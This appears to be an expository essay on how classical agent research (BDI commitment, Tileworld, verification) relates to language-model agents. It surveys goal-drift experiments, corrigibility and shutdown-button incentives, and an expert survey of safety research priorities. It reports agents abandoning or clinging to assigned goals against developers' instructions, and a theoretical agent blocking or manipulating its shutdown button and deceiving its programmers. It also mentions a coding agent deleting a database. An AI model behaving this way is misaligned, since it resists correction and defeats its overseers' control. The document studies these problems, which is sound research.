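A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff proved that it eventually will believe this, because they also took it as an axiom that no intention lasts forever. To conclude that the agent really succeeds, they had to assume that its beliefs are true. They also admitted that the theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which made it less useful than they wanted. A real robot with this strategy could search an empty warehouse until its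 battery ran out.

### Bold and cautious agents

A stopping condition has an effect only when the agent checks it, and checking takes time. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and the agent scores points by reaching them. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering what to do, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed quickly.

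Suppose a plan has ten steps and each reconsideration takes as long as one step. If nothing changes, a bold agent, which doesn't reconsider until the plan is finished, needs ten units of time after planning, while a cautious agent, which reconsiders at every step, needs about twenty. If the hole the agent is heading for disappears after the second step, the bold agent wastes eight more steps walking to an empty square. The cautious agent has spent only two units reconsidering and can already head elsewhere.

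Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its intentions, but it usually can't know that without reconsidering. Later researchers never agreed on a general rule, but they had a setting, from bold to cautious, that a programmer could adjust to suit the environment.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no such setting. Its goal is written in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and anything it reads later can lead it to pursue something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time *goal drift*.

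The test placed an agent in a simulated investment firm. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, while emails and news articles argued for cutting carbon emissions but never instructed it to change its goal. The main drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal when this pressure is added. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

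All four models drifted. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a target and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new money into the right stocks in all 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to drift by failing to act than by acting. They often bought the right new stocks but didn't sell the ones left over from the profit phase.

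Arike and colleagues altered the agent's history to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agent drifted much less, so the distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

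*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a second environment, where the agent ordered a queue of emergency patients, so inherited drift depends heavily on the task.

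Another of their tests resembles the cancelled order. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal, without telling the agent. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first.

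Qwen3-235B therefore wrongly abandoned its assigned goal after taking over from an agent that had drifted, and wrongly kept a withdrawn goal after a history of pursuing it. In both cases the model continued the agent behaviour shown in its context, so neither "bold" nor "cautious" describes the model well.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

In the rewritten-prompt test, the agent had no opportunity to prevent the change. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what a more capable agent would do if it had one. They call an agent *corrigible* if it meets at least four conditions:

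- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

The main difficulty is that an agent maximising a score U will also use U to judge a proposal to replace U. Adopting a different goal would probably achieve less of U, so the agent has a reason to resist. Knowing that its programmers meant to give it another goal doesn't change this, because their intentions don't count towards U. Penalties for deception don't remove the motive either, and the agent would look for ways to mislead people without meeting the programmers' definition of deception.

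Soares and colleagues studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. Rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button is the obvious solution, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the agent expects 10 points for finishing its work and c points for shutting down on command. Someone will press the button with probability one half, unless the agent gives up 1 point either to block the button or to make sure someone presses it.

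| Agent's choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 + c/2 |
| Block it | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Get someone to press it | c − 1 |

If c is below 8, the agent blocks the button. If c is above 12, it gets itself shut down, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. When interference costs only 0.01 points, c has to be within 0.02 of 10 to prevent both. The value of unfinished work also changes as the agent runs.

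A method called *utility indifference* automatically corrects the agent's reward when someone presses the button, so that its expected reward is the same as if nobody had. The agent then has no reason to spend resources on making a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two new problems.

One problem is that the agent won't give up anything, however small, to keep shutdown working in the systems it builds. If it writes software for construction machinery, and making the machines respond to a shutdown button takes slightly longer, it will leave that feature out.

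The agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because it considers only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin landed heads.

None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead proposed AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some dangerous incentives, and that designers can overcome the obvious objection that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down.

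### From a setting to a tendency

Goal drift revives the old problem of commitment. The designer still assigns a goal and wants the agent to keep it through distractions but drop it for good reasons, and both kinds of error still count as failure. The remedy is what changed. In a BDI program, a programmer could choose the strategy, then use a model checker to confirm a requirement such as

G(B cancelled → F ¬I deliver)

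A trained agent has no stored intention for this formula to refer to. Researchers can only measure how persistently it tends to pursue a goal, and the results change with the model, the wording of the prompt and the earlier text in its context. Menon and colleagues ran most of their experiments ten times, which is enough to show large differences between models but too few to rule out rare failures.

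Corrigibility is less clearly the same as the old problem. Rao and Georgeff asked when an agent should drop its own intentions. They did not need to ask whether it would stop people from changing them, because a robot with a fixed plan library has no plan for blocking a cancellation. The problem Soares and colleagues describe arises only in an agent that can predict a change to its goals, judge the change by its present goals and find a way to prevent it. Their argument is strongest for an agent that maximises a fixed score, and it is less clear how closely language-model agents fit that description.

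Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. Their results don't show this conflict: GPT-5.1 held its goal most firmly under pressure and also accepted a new goal immediately. But this was an easy test of corrigibility, because the goal had already changed before the agent could react.

### Putting a BDI loop around a language model

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, want to make commitment an explicit setting again. They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using language models for particular tasks. An agent with an explicit goal and limits on its search can work out when to stop looking for a flight, instead of booking one from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. They contrast this with a language-model agent that has to arrange a meeting with someone and, because that person is unavailable, arranges one with somebody else.

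Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) built an early version of such a system at the University of Utah, described in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*. Ordinary program code runs the loop and stores the beliefs and the current intention, while a small language model, Qwen3-8B, generates their contents and writes the plans. Each intention has a stopping condition, typically that the belief store contains an entry called "final_answer". The code checks this condition without relying on the model to judge whether the task is finished. If the condition isn't met, the agent plans again, up to a fixed number of cycles. This is close to blind commitment with a cycle limit, because the published algorithm doesn't test whether the task has become impossible or the user has withdrawn it.

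The agent answered 5 of 53 questions correctly (9.4%) on the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. With three attempts at each question, it answered 7 (13.2%). Starting with a library of 52 plans from earlier attempts didn't raise the single-attempt score. Lawton and colleagues attribute most failures to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools. They didn't test the same model without the loop, so we can't tell from the scores whether the loop helped.

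The agent can meet its stopping condition with a wrong answer. In one case, it was asked how many thousand hours a champion marathon runner would need to cover the distance to the Moon. It looked up the speed of light instead of the runner's pace and answered about 0.0004, when the correct answer was 17. It then stopped, because the condition was met once an entry called "final_answer" existed.

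## Whether researchers continued the old work or rediscovered it

The Utah researchers who put a BDI loop around a language model set out to use the older work. For most of the problems that returned after deep learning, it is less clear whether later researchers took them from the older work or rediscovered them. Citations provide part of the answer. The people involved have also given their own accounts, which tend to favour their own fields.

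### Citations of the older work

It is easiest to document that researchers continued the old work in the case of verification. When Russell and colleagues published their research agenda in *AI Magazine* in 2015, they opened the part on robust AI with a warning from Weld and Etzioni that people won't accept autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". Because a designer only partly knows the environment in which a robot will work, they suggested verifying that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Their only source for this was the 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues about the robot that searches a collapsed building. They also cited a 2006 chapter on adaptive agents by Diana Spears, who had published the work on the two rovers under the name Gordon.

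More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the agenda. But three items among more than eighty references are a weak connection to the older work, and few signatories are likely to have followed them up.

The side-effects problem has a more complicated history. Amodei and colleagues knew Weld and Etzioni's paper, but they mention it only near the end, in a list of related efforts, and remark that it deals mainly with classical planning. In their discussion of side effects, they instead credit informal notes on low-impact agents that Stuart Armstrong posted in 2012. They also independently identified the problem of a robot that resists other people's changes, which Weld and Etzioni had nearly described in 1994. None of their 170 references concerns the verification of BDI agents.

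*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* said there was little earlier work to cite. It suggested that the problems had rarely come up because side effects are much more likely in a complex environment, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can game its reward in a dangerous way. It praised the verification of the federal aircraft collision-avoidance system, but left such methods aside as often infeasible for modern machine learning. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* cited the constraints in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper as an approach unlikely to scale. At least two of the groups that revived the side-effects problem therefore knew of the 1994 paper and decided not to build on it, so they neither continued the old work nor rediscovered it.

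*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, quotes the same warning about society rejecting unsafe agents that the agenda quoted in 2015. Russell, who co-wrote the agenda, and Tegmark, who worked on it, both sat on the planning committee for the *Consensus*, so the quotation probably came from the agenda. The same few people appear throughout this history. Russell also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the 1995 textbook that includes the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner. Tegmark also worked on the 2023 plan for provably safe systems.

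Elsewhere in the Consensus, Song and colleagues say an AI system's goals are difficult to study because nobody can inspect them directly. One might expect a mention of BDI agents, whose goals were open to inspection by design, but the passage cites only recent research. This handful of influential documents suggests that the older questions survived better than the older methods, though it can't show how widely researchers in one field read work from the other.

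### The complaint about "agentic AI"

Agent researchers have been much blunter about recent work on language-model agents. Botti worries that newcomers who call their systems "agentic" will overlook decades of research on how to design and evaluate such systems. In one common design, a planner model hands subtasks to other models, which report back when they finish. Botti points out that this resembles the hierarchical planning of earlier multi-agent systems. In some early experiments with language-model agents, the agents got stuck in loops of asking each other questions, a failure that Botti thinks existing research on coordination could help explain. Dignum and Dignum list ten ideas from multi-agent research, including negotiation, trust and social norms. They judge that current agents largely lack six of these and have the other four only in a shallow or improvised form.

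AIhub (2025), a website where AI researchers write about their field, recorded similar views in a conversation among five of them that August. Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech said people at the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, the main meeting for agent researchers, were asking why everybody was writing new papers about what an agent is. He guessed that the mood at the big machine learning conferences was very different.

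Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University gave the most specific example, a recent paper that had reinvented the Contract Net. In this method from 1980 for sharing out work, an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the best bidder gets the contract. Dignum and Dignum describe an auction of this kind for delivery trucks. Each truck uses its position and planned route to work out how far it would have to detour to collect a parcel. If one truck would have to detour 30 km and another 12 km, the second wins. No central planner has to know every route, and trucks can join or leave at any time. Kraus thought that researchers who had read the old papers could have moved on to more interesting questions.

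Michael Littman of Brown University brought up an experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop. Somebody persuaded the model to stock tungsten cubes, and Littman judged the results terrible. Anthropic's researchers thought the problems were fixable. Littman thought the proposed fixes amounted to solving problems that agent researchers had been working on for decades.

These accounts are less independent than they look. *Contemporary Agent Technology* also warns about "reinventing the wheel", but it takes the phrase from an earlier paper and adds no new case. The critics also have something to gain, because their own papers become the foundations of a huge industry if today's agents continue their field. Botti recommends "agreement technologies", methods for negotiation and trust that Botti helped to develop, and Littman joked that the good news was that agent researchers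 still have jobs. Researchers on the other side have the opposite interest, because a problem with a new name looks like a discovery. The most credible testimony therefore comes from Dignum and Dignum, whose admission reflects badly on their own field. They write that agent researchers "failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University questioned whether the two fields were building the same thing. Engineers often split a job into several calls to a language model because a single long context becomes muddled. Dietterich thinks the result is usually a computer program with no more autonomy than any other, so its builders had little reason to read about autonomous agents. His argument is fair for a fixed chain of calls, but less convincing for a coding agent that decides by itself to delete a storage volume.

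### What the old methods could not do

The strongest defence of the newcomers is that the old methods needed people to enter an agent's knowledge by hand. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" as the main obstacle to wider use of rule-based systems. A program that stores the fact that rain is expected can recommend an umbrella only if somebody has also written a rule linking rain to umbrellas. Such a program fails on any question outside its rules, whereas a language model can attempt an answer to almost any question.

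When developers moved from rule bases to learned models, they gave up an easy way to make lasting changes to individual facts. A fact added to a rule base stays there for every later user, and an engineer can find and change it. A fact typed into a prompt lasts only for that session, and changing what the model has learned requires further training, which is expensive and may alter other behaviour.

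Agent researchers mostly concede that traditional agents lack flexibility. Dignum and Dignum call these agents controllable but limited. Botti writes that the older field's software platforms developed very slowly, and urges agent researchers to adopt language models. Das thought nobody in the field had foreseen such powerful models.

How much machine learning researchers lost by not reading the older work depends on what each method required. The Contract Net depends only on the messages that agents exchange, so it should work for language models much as it does for trucks, provided that the models' bids are honest and roughly accurate. Reinventing it was a waste of effort. AJPF needs named beliefs and a manageable number of choices, so a machine learning researcher who had read every paper about it in 2016 still could not have run it on a neural network. General warnings fall somewhere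 in between, because they apply to any kind of agent but are easy to rediscover, as Amodei and colleagues did with the warning about other people's changes.

### How experts ranked the revived problems

A problem can return without many people thinking it deserves money or attention. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to measure which kinds of technical safety research experts consider worthwhile. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. From a list of 105 research areas, respondents rated those they knew on two scales from 1 to 5:

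- **Importance:** whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that enough people had rated.

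| Research area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
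| Interpretability foundations | 7–8 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Agent monitoring, which includes the runtime monitors described earlier, ranked fourth and was among the five areas on which respondents agreed most. Formal verification ranked 54th. Guaranteed safe AI belongs to "verifiable architectures", which ranked 45th and divided respondents more than any other area. Interpretability spans more than one area, so it has no single rank. Respondents were keener on finding out whether its methods can be trusted than on analysing more features and circuits, which was the second most disputed area.

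The results were partly encouraging for agent researchers, since every area concerned with interactions between several agents ranked in the top 30. But an area that included mechanism design (writing rules under which self-interested agents behave well) ranked only 64th, though Dignum and Dignum consider it central to their field's contribution.

With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, and their tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, so the standard error of the average is

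√(2.97 / 12) ≈ 0.5

The area would rank about 28th if the average were that much higher and about 58th if it were that much lower. Neither change would bring the area close to monitoring.

The scoring also favours quick results, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts long-term research at a disadvantage. This probably lowered formal verification's score. But the people who rated it had all chosen "theoretical foundations and provable safety" as a subject they knew, so the low score doesn't come from outsiders. The survey also closed before much of the recent progress in AI-written proofs, and the same people might now rate formal verification as more tractable.

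The survey barely covers some of the older problems, and side effects and reward hacking appear in none of its 105 area names. The four areas about systems other than language models, including robotics and safe reinforcement learning, received too few ratings to be ranked. Shields and most verified BDI agents belong to these areas, so the survey provides no evidence about the settings where the classical methods work best.

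### The place of verification in the Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the April 2025 conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, and contributors to the document include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems follows what Song and colleagues call a classic safety engineering framework: specify what the system should do, validate that this is what people want, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. The old distinction between verification and validity remains a highly respected way to organise the subject.

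Song and colleagues give guaranteed safety its own subsection, which covers three lines of research: turning learned algorithms into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from verified parts. Russell and colleagues had already recommended the third in 2015, and Dietterich called narrow components almost the only hope of proving a system correct. But Song and colleagues also write that current techniques can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The same chapter then covers interpretability as another source of evidence about whether a system meets its specification. The document is meant to include many points of view and doesn't rank them, so a subsection is evidence that a topic is respectable but not that it is a priority.

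In 2015 "validity" referred to whether designers had built the right system. The Consensus calls this "validation" and uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The field now gives much more attention to measurement, which may explain the change. The Consensus also puts its chapter on assessing risks before the one on building systems.

### Why some problems regained standing

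The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that visible failures led researchers back to these problems. Several groups developed impact penalties between 2018 and 2020, years before a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. After the deletion, commentators asked for tighter permissions and showed no interest in penalties. Failures may influence which remedies people adopt more than which problems researchers study.

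Ease of measurement explains more. O'Brien and colleagues classify nine of their top 15 areas as evaluation, detection or monitoring, and reward hacking now has benchmarks that give each model a percentage score. But formal verification ranked only 54th, even though neural network verification has had a regular competition with precise scores for years. Most of the competition's tests check properties such as whether a network gives a slightly altered image the same label. A score seems to raise a problem's standing only when it measures something people fear in the systems they use.

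The availability of tools is the explanation that best fits the cases. Researchers ran many experiments on Wooldridge's question about whether a program believes its own messages once they could train probes on language models. AJPF was a good tool throughout, but it didn't run on the agents that most people were building. AI-written proofs further test this explanation, because they have made ordinary software much less work to verify, and ARIA has moved funding in that direction.

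The effect of funding is harder to isolate, since funders also follow expert opinion. O'Brien and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted $25 million for benchmarks of agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 other research topics. ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI was larger than either sum, yet the approach it supported was part of the survey's most disputed area. The programme was less than two years old at the time, so its funding had had little time to influence expert opinion.

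Botti's explanation is that new labels hide old results, but vocabulary is probably a minor factor. Amodei and colleagues found Weld and Etzioni's paper even though they shared almost none of its terms, and the strongest complaints are about the word "agent", which both fields use. A bigger factor may be that the two groups attend different conferences. Dietterich suggested sending agent researchers to speak at the machine learning conferences.

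Better communication would distribute credit more fairly, but it might not change which problems get attention. Formal verification's origins in the logic-based tradition are the best documented, and it had advocates who were well known in both fields, but the experts still ranked it far below monitoring.
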